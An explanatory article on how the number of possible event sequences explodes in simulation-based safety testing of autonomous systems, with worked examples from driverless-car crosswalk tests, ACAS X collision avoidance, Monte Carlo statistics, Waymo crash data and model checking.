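# Search-space explosion in testing how autonomous systems interact with their environments

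## How a test of a system in its environment is set up

Autonomous systems are machines or programs that act on their own observations, such as driverless cars, software that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and AI agents that work inside other software. Much of their safety testing happens in simulation, where engineers run the system repeatedly, vary what the environment does from one run to the next, and check whether anything unsafe happens. Because the system and the environment keep responding to each other, a failure is a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the interaction. This growth is the search-space explosion, and the field's methods are mostly ways of finding failures while running only a tiny fraction of the sequences.

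In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues simulated about the simplest traffic scene that shows the problem. A car drives at 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second) towards a crosswalk on an otherwise empty two-lane road, while a pedestrian walks towards the same crosswalk from the side. The driving software is based on the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. They adapted it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, which makes the car stop at the crosswalk. The car's sensors measure the pedestrian's position and speed with some error.

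In one version, the pedestrian starts four metres from the middle of the car's lane and walks at 1.4 metres per second, reaching it after about 2.9 seconds. If the car starts 35 metres away, as in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), it takes about 3.1 seconds at a steady speed. Hardly anything has to go wrong for the two to collide. The pedestrian walks a nearly straight course, and the driving software ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road, so the car has very little time to respond once the pedestrian does.

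Examining the car alone would not reveal the collision. The car drives correctly on an empty road, and it has a rule for stopping when someone is on the crosswalk. The collision depends on where the car and the pedestrian are at a particular moment, which depends on everything that happened before. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that failures result from a series of interactions, so the analysis has to cover the system and its environment together.

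### The parts of a test

The *system under test* is the autonomous system whose safety is in question, here the driving software. The *environment* is everything the system interacts with during the test, including the pedestrian, the road and the car's own sensors. The sensors count as part of the environment because the driving software has no control over their errors, which a tester will want to vary.

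A *disturbance* is something the tester can vary at one time step, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's move. Testers often vary several things at once. In the crosswalk test, the tester chooses six numbers for each pedestrian at each step: two for acceleration (along the road and across it), two for the errors in measured speed and two for the errors in measured position. The *disturbance sequence* is the list of disturbances over a test, one entry per time step, and the *horizon* is the number of steps. Koren and colleagues tried horizons of 50, 75 and 100 steps and found that only 100 was long enough to cover the scene. At 100 steps, a disturbance sequence contains 600 numbers for one pedestrian and 1,200 for two.

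The *simulator* is the program that works out what happens. Its output is a *trajectory*, the sequence of states that the car and its surroundings pass through, where a state holds whatever the simulator needs in order to carry on from that moment. For a whole run:

s = f(x)

Here x = (x(1), …, x(T)) is the disturbance sequence and T is the horizon. The trajectory is s = (s(1), …, s(T+1)), where s(1) is the starting state. The function f is the simulator, with the system under test, the environment and the starting state all built in. The tester keeps these fixed, so x is the only thing that changes between runs. For a single step:

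s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t))

The state and the disturbance at time t together determine the next state. (The letter f denotes both the whole run and a single step of it.) In each step, the simulator applies the disturbance, the sensors turn the new situation into an observation, the system under test picks an action, and the environment moves to its next state. Repeating this step T times produces the whole trajectory.

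Both equations assume that the disturbances are the only source of randomness in the simulation, so the same x always gives the same s. Some simulators have other randomness that the tester does not control, so the same disturbance sequence can cause a crash in one run but not in another.

The tester chooses what counts as a disturbance, within limits. A tester can freely pick a wind speed but not a sequence of camera images, because the images depend on where the car has driven. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend varying a description of the surroundings and letting the simulator generate the sensor readings.

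### What counts as a failure, and how likely it is

A test also needs a safety requirement, a rule that every trajectory either satisfies or violates. For aircraft, the usual rule is that two planes must never have a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

The rule for what counts as a failure affects how useful the search results are. Koren and colleagues counted every collision as a failure. When the pedestrian started two metres from the middle of the lane instead of four, their search found a collision in which the pedestrian turned towards the car, which gives the car's designers nothing to fix. They concluded that the rule should cover only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility.

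Even a well-drawn rule leaves a related trouble. As Lee and colleagues point out, in many settings some failure is almost always reachable: an oncoming driver can swerve into the car's lane at the last moment, and no driving software could prevent the crash. What separates such a case from a worrying one is how often it would happen. Hence the *disturbance model*, a probability distribution p(x) that gives the likelihood of each disturbance sequence in real operation. (Where disturbances vary continuously, p(x) is a probability density.)

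Disturbance models come from data or expert judgement, and they can be crude. In the crosswalk test, accelerations and sensor errors follow bell curves centred on zero, so a typical pedestrian keeps walking. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behaviour might depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. Their disturbances are errors in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. They wrote p(x) as a specification for a sensor instead of measuring a real one. The error along the road has a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2 centimetres for every metre of distance, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. They argue that a sensor meeting the specification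 has errors no larger than this, so the truck should be at least as safe as it appears in simulation. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on smaller errors never being more dangerous than larger ones.

### Three tasks

With f, p(x) and a requirement in place, a tester can set out to do three different things. *Falsification* is the search for any failure at all:

find an x such that f(x) violates the requirement

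An engineer who wants to know whether the system can fail, and in what way, needs only this. It does not use the disturbance model, so the failure it produces may be a far-fetched one. Looking for the *most likely failure* removes that weakness:

maximise p(x) over all x such that f(x) violates the requirement

The answer tells the engineer which single course of events to worry about first. It also sets a ceiling, since, as Koren and colleagues note, every other failure is at most as likely. The ceiling applies to failing sequences one at a time, however. A million sequences that are each somewhat less likely than the worst can together be far more likely than it is. For the total there is the *failure probability*:

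P(fail) = Σ p(x) · 1[f(x) violates the requirement]

The sum is over all disturbance sequences (an integral when they are continuous), and the bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is the number that matters for certification, which determines whether the system fails rarely enough to go into service.

The tasks come from different fields. Falsification comes largely from control engineering, where two free toolboxes, S-TaLiRo and Breach, became the standard benchmarks. Both take a model of a control system and a formally written requirement, and search for an input that breaks the requirement. The search for the most likely failure developed in aviation. Lee and colleagues used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to succeed the collision-avoidance system that airliners had long carried, and reported their findings to the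 development team.

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) put these lines of work and the estimation of failure probabilities into one notation, which the equations above use. Three of them, Anthony Corso, Robert Moss and Mykel Kochenderfer, then wrote the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* with Sydney Katz, which MIT Press announced for November 2026. It covers falsification and failure probability alongside formal methods, which are meant to provide proof.

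### What the simulator lets the tester do

Formal methods are usually *white-box*, meaning they work from the system's internal design. At best, they prove that no disturbance sequence can make the system violate the requirement, which no number of simulations can do. In 2021, however, Corso and colleagues judged that such proofs were feasible for small neural networks but generally not for networks with millions or billions of parameters. *Black-box testing* uses only inputs and observed outcomes. It works on almost any system that can be run, but it generally cannot show that failures are absent. It also suits companies that would rather not disclose how their software works. Warner and colleagues, for example, connected their search program to the truck's planning software by exchanging messages, without changing the planner.

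Even when testers treat the system as a black box, they can have different amounts of control over the simulator, and this largely determines which search methods they can use. With the least control, the tester submits a complete disturbance sequence and gets back a pass/fail verdict or, preferably, a number measuring how close the run came to failure. This is enough for methods that search over whole sequences.

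Many simulators also run step by step, which lets the tester choose each disturbance based on what has happened so far. In the interface that Koren and colleagues used, INITIALIZE resets the simulator to its starting state. STEP applies one disturbance and returns its probability and whether a failure has occurred. ISTERMINAL reports whether the run has ended, either in a failure or by reaching the horizon. If the simulator's state is visible, a search program can also recognise a promising situation, such as a pedestrian near the kerb with the car close by, however it came about. Otherwise, the program can use only its record of past disturbances.

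The simulators that give testers the most control can save a state and return to it later. A tester who has reached a promising situation at step 80 of 100 can then try many continuations from there. Without this function, the tester has to replay the run by resetting the simulator and applying the same 80 disturbances again. Replay leads back to the same state as long as the tester controls all the randomness, but each new continuation requires simulating those 80 steps again.

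Lee and colleagues tested the ACAS X software as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. They could control the simulation only through *seeds*, the numbers from which a random number generator produces its draws. The same seed always gives the same disturbance, so testers can replay a run. But neighbouring seeds give disturbances no more alike than any other two seeds do, so a tester cannot use them to make a gust slightly stronger and see whether that helps.

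### The lost-readings example

A toy system shows how the definitions fit together and is small enough to analyze exactly. A controller relies on a sensor that sends 20 readings, one per time step. Each reading is lost with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The system fails if it loses five readings in a row.

The horizon is T = 20. The disturbance x(t) is 1 if reading t gets lost and 0 if it arrives, so a disturbance sequence is a string of 20 ones and zeros. The state is the number of readings lost in an unbroken row up to that moment. It starts at 0, goes up by one with each loss and drops back to 0 when a reading arrives, except that once it reaches 5 the system has failed and the state stays at 5. A sequence with k losses has probability

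p(x) = 0.1^k · 0.9^(20−k)

The probability depends only on how many readings are lost in total, but whether the system fails depends on how many are lost in a row. If readings 3 to 6 and 8 to 11 are lost, the system survives all eight losses because reading 7 arrives in between. If only readings 3 to 7 are lost, it fails after five.

The simulation always draws all 20 readings, even when the system has already failed. If the first five are lost, for example, readings 6 to 20 are still drawn as lost or received and still count towards p(x). All sequences therefore have the same length, and their probabilities add up to one. Many real simulators stop at the moment of failure instead, which makes probabilities hard to compare because the probability of a run that ends early is a product of fewer factors. Warner and colleagues note this problem in their truck results, where the figures for random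 runs without a collision cover the entire simulation, while those for the collisions they found stop at the impact.

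## Why neither listing every sequence nor random testing is enough

Each reading in the lost-readings example either arrives or gets lost, so 20 readings give 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences. A computer can simulate a system this simple a million times in seconds. An engineer who simulated every sequence would find all the failing ones and could add up their probabilities to get the exact failure probability. No other test of the example gives as much information, but most real tests have too many sequences to simulate them all.

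### Counting the sequences

Suppose the tester has b choices at each step. Every sequence can continue in b ways, so each added step multiplies the count by b, and a horizon of T steps gives b^T sequences. If there are m independent actors with b choices each, a single step has b^m combinations, and the whole test has

(b^m)^T = b^(mT)

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of actors times the number of steps, so adding a second driver enlarges the search space exactly as much as doubling the length of the test.

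Take an autonomous car merging onto a motorway. A driver in the lane it wants to join can hold speed, brake or accelerate, and chooses again every second for 20 seconds. That makes 3^20 sequences, or about 3.5 billion. If one simulation takes a second of processor time, a single processor needs 110 years to run them all, and a thousand processors need 40 days. A determined company could do it, though it would have to start again after every change to the software. More drivers put the task out of reach:

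| Other drivers | Sequences | Time on 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3^20 ≈ 3.5 billion | 40 days |
| 2 | 3^40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 | 385 million years |
| 3 | 3^60 ≈ 4.2 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^18 years |

Faster hardware helps little. A thousand times more computing power extends the longest test for which every sequence can be listed by about six seconds with one driver and by two seconds with three. Shorter time steps increase the number of sequences as much as extra drivers do. If the single driver chooses every half second instead of every second, the count goes from 3^20 to 3^40.

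The crosswalk test is small by the field's standards, with 100 steps and six numbers to set at each. Even if the tester allows only a high and a low value for each number, there are 64 combinations per step and 64^100 sequences, about 4 × 10^180.

The count treats every sequence as a separate case, although many lead to the same situation. Merging equivalent states can reduce the count considerably. Without such a reduction, the growth also affects methods other than listing. Corso and colleagues point out that formal verification scales poorly to large problems because it considers every possible execution, and that optimisation methods working on whole sequences must search a space that grows exponentially with the horizon.

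### What continuous disturbances add

Wind speeds and sensor errors can take any value in a range, so even a single step has infinitely many possible sequences. A tester can try only a grid of values from each range, but ten values for each of the 600 numbers in the crosswalk test make 10^600 combinations.

The tester also has to infer what happens at values between those tested. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives the standard estimate of how many evaluations this takes. Suppose a function has d variables and the tester knows only that it is Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. Estimating its minimum or average to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations on a grid. In the crosswalk test, the function could be the closest distance between the car and the pedestrian,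 and d is 600.

Driving software often breaks even this condition. The crosswalk car ignores a pedestrian until its sensors place that person in the road. When someone stands at the edge, a centimetre of sensor error can decide whether the car brakes now or some steps later, so the closest distance between car and pedestrian can change abruptly. A failure may then lie between two neighbouring grid points that both pass. Testing on a grid over continuous disturbances, however fine, therefore cannot rule out failures between its points unless the tester knows more about how the system behaves there.

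### Size and rarity are different difficulties

Of the 1,048,576 sequences in the lost-readings example, 262,008 (25%) contain five losses in a row, but the failure probability is only about 1.45 in 10,000.

The probability is easy to work out. A fatal run of losses can start at the first reading, with probability 0.1^5 = 0.00001. Or it can start at any of readings 2 to 16, in which case the reading before it must have arrived, and the probability is 0.9 × 0.1^5 = 0.000009. Fifteen such starting points and the one at the beginning add up to 0.000145. (Sequences with two separate fatal runs enter this sum twice, but they are so unlikely that the correction is below one in a hundred million.)

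The two figures differ so much because most of the possible sequences almost never happen. Ten or more of the 20 readings are lost in 59% of all possible sequences, but in operation, with a loss rate of one in ten, that happens about seven times in a million. Most of the failing sequences are among these improbable ones.

The results therefore depend heavily on how the tester draws the sequences. If a fair coin decides whether each reading is lost, all sequences are equally likely and about one run in four fails. This finds failures quickly, but the 25% doesn't estimate how often the system fails in use unless the tester corrects for the coin with importance sampling. Drawing each loss with its real probability of 0.1 gives the right frequency, but only about one run in 6,900 fails.

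People often run together the size of the space and the rarity of failure, perhaps because real systems tend to have both. Changing only the number of readings in the example pulls them apart:

| Readings per test | Sequences | Failure probability | Random runs per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.000145 | 6,900 |
| 100,000 | a number with 30,103 digits | 0.59 | fewer than 2 |

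With five readings, listing every sequence takes only 32 runs, and random testing is very wasteful. With 100,000 readings, there are too many sequences to list, but a random run is more likely than not to fail. Neither method is enough for a car with a good safety record in ordinary traffic, because there are too many sequences to list and failures are too rare for random testing to be practical.

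### What random testing costs

Random testing, or *Monte Carlo* testing, means drawing disturbance sequences from the disturbance model p(x), simulating each one and counting the failures. If k of N runs fail, the estimated failure probability is k/N.

The first failure takes 1/p runs on average, but the number varies widely. In the lost-readings example, 6,900 runs have a 37% chance of producing no failure. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about 20,700 runs.

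Measuring p takes longer than finding a failure. Each run is a trial that fails with probability p, so the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/N. What matters in practice is the error relative to p itself, so divide by p²:

relative variance = (1 − p)/(pN) ≈ 1/(pN)

The typical relative error is one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, pN. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 690,000 runs in the example. That is two thirds of the effort of listing every sequence, which would give the exact answer.

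For p = 10^-6, the same accuracy takes 100 million runs. In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, a study of rare failures in wireless networks, López (2026) reports that the computation required by plain Monte Carlo explodes at probabilities of 10^-6 and below. López measures this computation in simulator steps, because a run that does not fail usually continues to the horizon. By that measure, long tests lose much of their apparent advantage. The tests with 5, 20 and 100,000 readings need roughly 500,000, 138,000 and 170,000 simulated readings per failure.

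The formula for the variance does not contain b, m or T, so for a given p, random testing needs the same number of runs whether a sequence consists of 20 coin tosses or 1,200 continuous numbers. It also needs no grid and no assumption that the system behaves smoothly. But it makes no use of what happens in the runs that pass. A run in which the sensor lost four readings in a row, one short of failure, counts the same as a run in which it lost none.

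### What a clean record supports

Test campaigns on good systems often find no failures. The estimate k/N is then zero, which is not credible. It is more useful to find the largest failure probability p that would still make N tests without a failure plausible.

If the true failure probability is p, then N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

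N · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/N

This is the *rule of three*. After N runs without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below 3/N. The 95% means that if p were above 3/N, N runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief about p with the data, gives nearly the same limit if the prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Corso and colleagues note that a Bayesian tester can also start from a prior estimate of p.

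To support a claim that the failure probability p is below 0.0001, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000 runs.

The survey by Corso and colleagues gives a different formula for the same situation. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from its true value. For N runs without a failure and an acceptable failure probability p0, it reads

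Pr[P(fail) ≥ p0] ≤ 2 · exp(−2 · N · p0²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives N = ln(40)/(2 · p0²). For p0 = 0.0001, N is about 184 million runs, about 6,000 times as many as the exact calculation requires.

Both results are correct, but Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs because it has to hold for every quantity between 0 and 1, including the outcome of a test that fails half the time, which varies as much as possible. The outcome of a test that rarely fails varies far less, but the inequality doesn't account for this. Its number of runs therefore grows with 1/p0² instead of 1/p0, and the gap widens as p0 gets smaller. At p0 = 10^-6, the exact calculation gives 3 million runs and Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.8 trillion. The exact calculation is the better way to judge whether random testing is practical, and it is no harder to do.

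The rule of three applies only if the runs are independent draws from p(x) and the system stays the same throughout. A targeted search for failures that finds none does not meet the first condition.

### From simulated runs to road miles

The same calculation works for driving on real roads, with a mile in place of a run. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to prove themselves. US traffic in 2013 killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial with failure probability F and wrote C for the desired confidence:

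n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − F)

Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a fatality rate of at most 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death. The rule of three gives the same answer, 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^-8. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

They called this a lower bound, since it assumes that no one dies. One death would push the distance to about 435 million miles. Harder questions take much longer, as their results show:

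| What the miles should establish, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures, a rate no worse than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

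The second row follows from the relative-error rule. Estimating a rate to within 20% at this confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. At human drivers' fatality rate, it takes 8.8 billion miles of driving to observe 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale.

Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has driven about the distance in the top left corner. Its taxis, which operate in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) in Fortune, the company's analysis found 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

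Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare their rate of injury-causing crashes with that of human drivers. Waymo puts the human benchmark at 3.77 such crashes per million miles, or about 1,020 over the whole distance, and its cars had about 180. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for humans, over roughly 50 million miles.

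Serious injuries are closer to the limit. The published figures imply three such crashes for Waymo, compared with about 58 at the human rate. With so few crashes, chance could easily have made the count one or seven, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. But even the upper end of an exact 95% interval for Waymo's count, just under nine, is far below 58.

By its own account, Waymo has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category. At the national rate from 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. The comparison with RAND's 275 million miles is loose, because that benchmark covers all US roads and Waymo's data covers only city streets.

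Data can also be too scarce when an engineer wants to measure one particular kind of failure, because it is rarer than all failures combined and so takes more miles to measure. Waymo's cars show a clear reduction of 82% in airbag crashes as a whole. They had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, against an expected 13, and that difference is not statistically significant.

Keeping the system unchanged is harder on the road than in simulation. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them by release would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has done so far, but less useful for judging whether the latest release is safe. Waymo addresses that through separate checks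 before each release.

The environment also has to stay the same. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Sataua reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after three entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a crash rate would not count them.

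Waymo's record does not refute Kalra and Paddock either, since they doubted that anyone could collect such evidence *before* release. Waymo gathered its driverless miles in the cities where it runs its taxi service, when the public was already exposed to any safety problems.

### Why learning methods starve too

Random testing wastes nearly all its runs. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of crashes also makes it hard for machine learning to improve on this, whether a program learns to steer the other vehicles towards a crash or the car learns to avoid one.

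Liu and Feng compare the *curse of rarity* with the older *curse of dimensionality*, the explosion in the number of cases as variables multiply. Size alone has not stopped learning programs, which have become better than any human player at the board game Go, even though Liu and Feng put its state space at 10^360 in the 2022 version of their paper. But those programs can learn from the win or loss that ends every game, whereas almost every drive ends without incident.

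Their argument concerns how neural networks learn. At each step, training software averages over a batch of examples to estimate the *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the network. Suppose that only a share ρ of the examples is safety-critical, and that the contributions of all the others average out to zero. The ordinary examples then add noise to the estimate without adding any direction. Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate with one that sets the ordinary contributions to zero, and prove that

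variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using critical examples only

The proof assumes that critical and ordinary examples make equally large contributions on average. This is expected to be roughly true at the start of training, when the network's settings are still random. If one example in a million is critical, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance.

Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity, which sounds more severe than it is because they define rarity as a logarithm, r = −log10(ρ), so 10^r is 1/ρ. When learning from unselected data, the variance grows in inverse proportion to the share of critical examples, much as the relative variance of Monte Carlo testing grows in inverse proportion to p.

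Discarding the ordinary examples removes their noise but does not produce any critical ones. If one example in a million is critical, a batch of a thousand will nearly always be empty once the ordinary ones are discarded. Someone also has to decide which examples are critical, and crashes alone are not enough. According to the 2022 version, the car must also learn from near misses in which it avoided the crash, because it needs examples of success as well as failure.

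Rare failures and large numbers of variables are hard to handle together, because each interferes with the usual remedy for the other. Importance sampling makes rare failures more frequent, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which has largely confined it to short scenes with few vehicles. Deep learning can handle many variables but needs informative examples, which are scarce when failures are rare. Liu and Feng propose making more use of the rare data, building models that generalise better from little data, and designing cars that get into critical situations less often. They describe their own earlier work as a large step towards reducing the variance. In that work, an adversary controlling the surrounding traffic learned only from safety-critical states.

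Parts of the paper are out of date. It starts from the premise that no highly automated cars were commercially available and attributes this to a gap in safety performance, which no longer matches Waymo's results on city streets. Critical data is still scarce, however. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) cites a case in which the hazardous scenes selected from 6.4 million miles of driving logs made up 0.03% of the data.

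Later papers have tended to build on the argument rather than dispute it. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) starts from the curse of rarity and constructs crash scenes backwards in time from the collision. Driving agents trained on these scenes drove more safely. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the driving agent estimate when it could not handle a situation, hand control to an expert or a fallback program, and learn from how the takeover went. They report that this reduced safety violations.

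Both approaches make better use of rare events, and their success supports Liu and Feng's diagnosis, but neither shows how many kinds of dangerous event are still missing from the training data. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey of models that generate driving scenes, warns that a generator steered towards danger may keep producing the same narrow set of cases, and that the field still has no standard way to measure how much of the range of rare cases a generator covers.

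## Making the set of sequences smaller before searching it

Many different sequences amount to the same test. After ten readings in the lost-readings example there are 1,024 possible histories, but the rest of the test depends only on how many readings in a row the system has just lost and whether it has already failed. A tester can treat histories that match on both as one without missing any failures. The other ways of shrinking the set depend on an assumption about what failures look like, and they can miss failures when that assumption is wrong.

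### Merging sequences that reach the same state

A system has the *Markov property* if its future depends only on its present state and the disturbances still to come. In such a system, two sequences that reach the same state at the same time have the same chance of failing afterwards, so the tester needs to calculate that chance only once.

Write v(s, r) for the probability of failure when the system has just lost s readings in a row and r readings are still to come. The next reading either goes missing, with probability 0.1, and s rises by one, or it arrives and s drops to 0:

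v(s, r) = 0.1 · v(s+1, r−1) + 0.9 · v(0, r−1)

The calculation starts at the end of the test. With no readings left, v is 0 for any s below 5, because the system has survived. If s is 5, v is always 1. Everything else follows row by row:

| Readings left | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
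| 6 | 0.000019 | 0.000109 | 0.001009 | 0.010009 | 0.100009 |
| 20 | 0.000145 | 0.000235 | 0.001135 | 0.010134 | 0.100122 |

For example, with six readings left and none just lost, v is 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.9 × 0.00001 = 0.000019. The test begins with 20 readings left and s = 0, and the entry for those values matches the earlier figure of 1.45 in 10,000.

The full table covers 6 states and 20 steps. The column for s = 5 needs no calculation, so 100 small calculations replace 1,048,576 simulations. Each extra reading doubles the number of sequences but adds only five calculations, so the test with 100,000 readings takes 500,000 calculations.

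In their survey, Corso and colleagues give the rule for any system with the Markov property whose simulator has no randomness besides the disturbances:

v(s) = Σ p(x | s) · v(s′)

The sum runs over the disturbances x that can occur in state s, and s′ is the state that x leads to. The state includes the time remaining. The table gives the danger of every state as well as the overall failure probability. Importance sampling can use the danger values to steer simulations towards failures.

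A more complicated controller needs a larger state. Suppose it switched to a backup sensor after eight losses in total. Two histories with the same current run of losses could then have different futures, so each of the table's 6 states would need a separate entry for each total from 0 to 8, for as many as 54 states.

### Model checking and the state explosion

*Model checking* applies this idea to mathematical models of real systems. A model checker takes the starting state, tries every disturbance, adds any new state to a list, and repeats this for each state on the list until it finds no new states. If the list contains no failure, no disturbance sequence can make the model fail. *Probabilistic* model checking also calculates how likely the failures are.

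*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) examines an early version of ACAS X by modelling two aircraft 40 seconds before their paths cross. The state consists of the height difference, the two climb rates, the latest advice to the pilot, and whether the pilot is following it. Random changes in the climb rates have five possible outcomes each second, which allows about 9 × 10^27 sequences in 40 seconds. The coarsest grid has 21 values for each of the three continuous variables, or 9,261 combinations. The advice and the pilot's response multiply this by at most 13, giving no more than about 120,000 states, which a computer can go through easily.

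In the worst starting position, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 6.9 in 10,000. It fell to 2.3 in 100 million when the pilot always reacted at once, so late or missing reactions accounted for nearly all the risk. In one of the most likely remaining collisions, the intruder began to climb, then began to lose the height it had gained just as ACAS X told the pilot to descend. Random testing would need about 43 million runs on average to produce one collision this rare.

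Von Essen and Giannakopoulou had to simplify a great deal to get these answers. They reduced horizontal movement to a countdown, so neither aircraft can turn, and they left out any third aircraft. They also analysed an older version of ACAS X because access to the current one was restricted.

A third aircraft would add its own height difference and climb rate, multiplying the number of states by 21 × 21 = 441. A fourth would multiply it by 441 again. Merging removes the exponential growth with the length of the test, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem called the *state explosion*.

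Real heights and climb rates are also continuous, so the results hold for the grid but only approximately for the aircraft. The estimated collision probability fell as von Essen and Giannakopoulou refined the grid, which suggests that a coarse grid overstates the risk, though they point out that this is not guaranteed. A guarantee requires a set that certainly includes every state the modelled system can reach. If that set contains no near-collision, the real system is safe as long as the aircraft move as the model assumes. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two simplified systems inspired by ACAS X in this way.

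A mathematical proof can cover continuous motion without a grid, but it also needs simplifications. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved which advice is safe at which relative positions of the two aircraft and compared the result with the system's lookup table. They found that parts of the table are provably safe, but that following it in some situations could lead to a near-collision. Their proof assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed, so it does not cover the manoeuvring intruder in von Essen and Giannakopoulou's example.

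A tester often cannot merge histories when the system is a black box, such as the ACAS X program that Lee and colleagues tested, because two histories that look the same from outside may leave the program in different internal states. Treating the whole history as the state is safe, but then no two histories match, and the tester still has b^T sequences to search.

### Covering every combination of a few factors

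Testers of ordinary software have long dealt with the explosion by leaving most combinations untested. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10^20 combinations. *Combinatorial interaction testing* covers every combination of values for every set of t inputs, where t is small. If t is 2, every value of each input appears with every value of every other input in at least one test.

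This takes surprisingly few tests, because each one covers many combinations at once. Let k be the number of inputs, v the number of values (not the failure probability of the last formula), and C(k, t) the number of ways to choose t inputs out of k. There are C(k, t) · v^t combinations to cover, and a single test covers C(k, t) of them, so the number of tests is at least

C(k, t) · v^t / C(k, t) = v^t

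Covering all pairs for the device takes at least 100 tests, and one existing tool does it in 180. Covering all combinations of four takes at least 10,000, and Kuhn and his co-authors estimate 20,000 in practice. Adding inputs requires few extra tests, since the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of inputs.

The method finds every fault if no fault needs more than t conditions at once. Kuhn and his co-authors examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing all pairs of conditions would have caught 97% of the software faults that led to medical device recalls, and the most complex of these faults needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, no recorded failure needed more than six. However, only 109 of the 342 recall reports were detailed enough to use, and failures that need many conditions may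 also be missing from such records because nobody could reproduce them.

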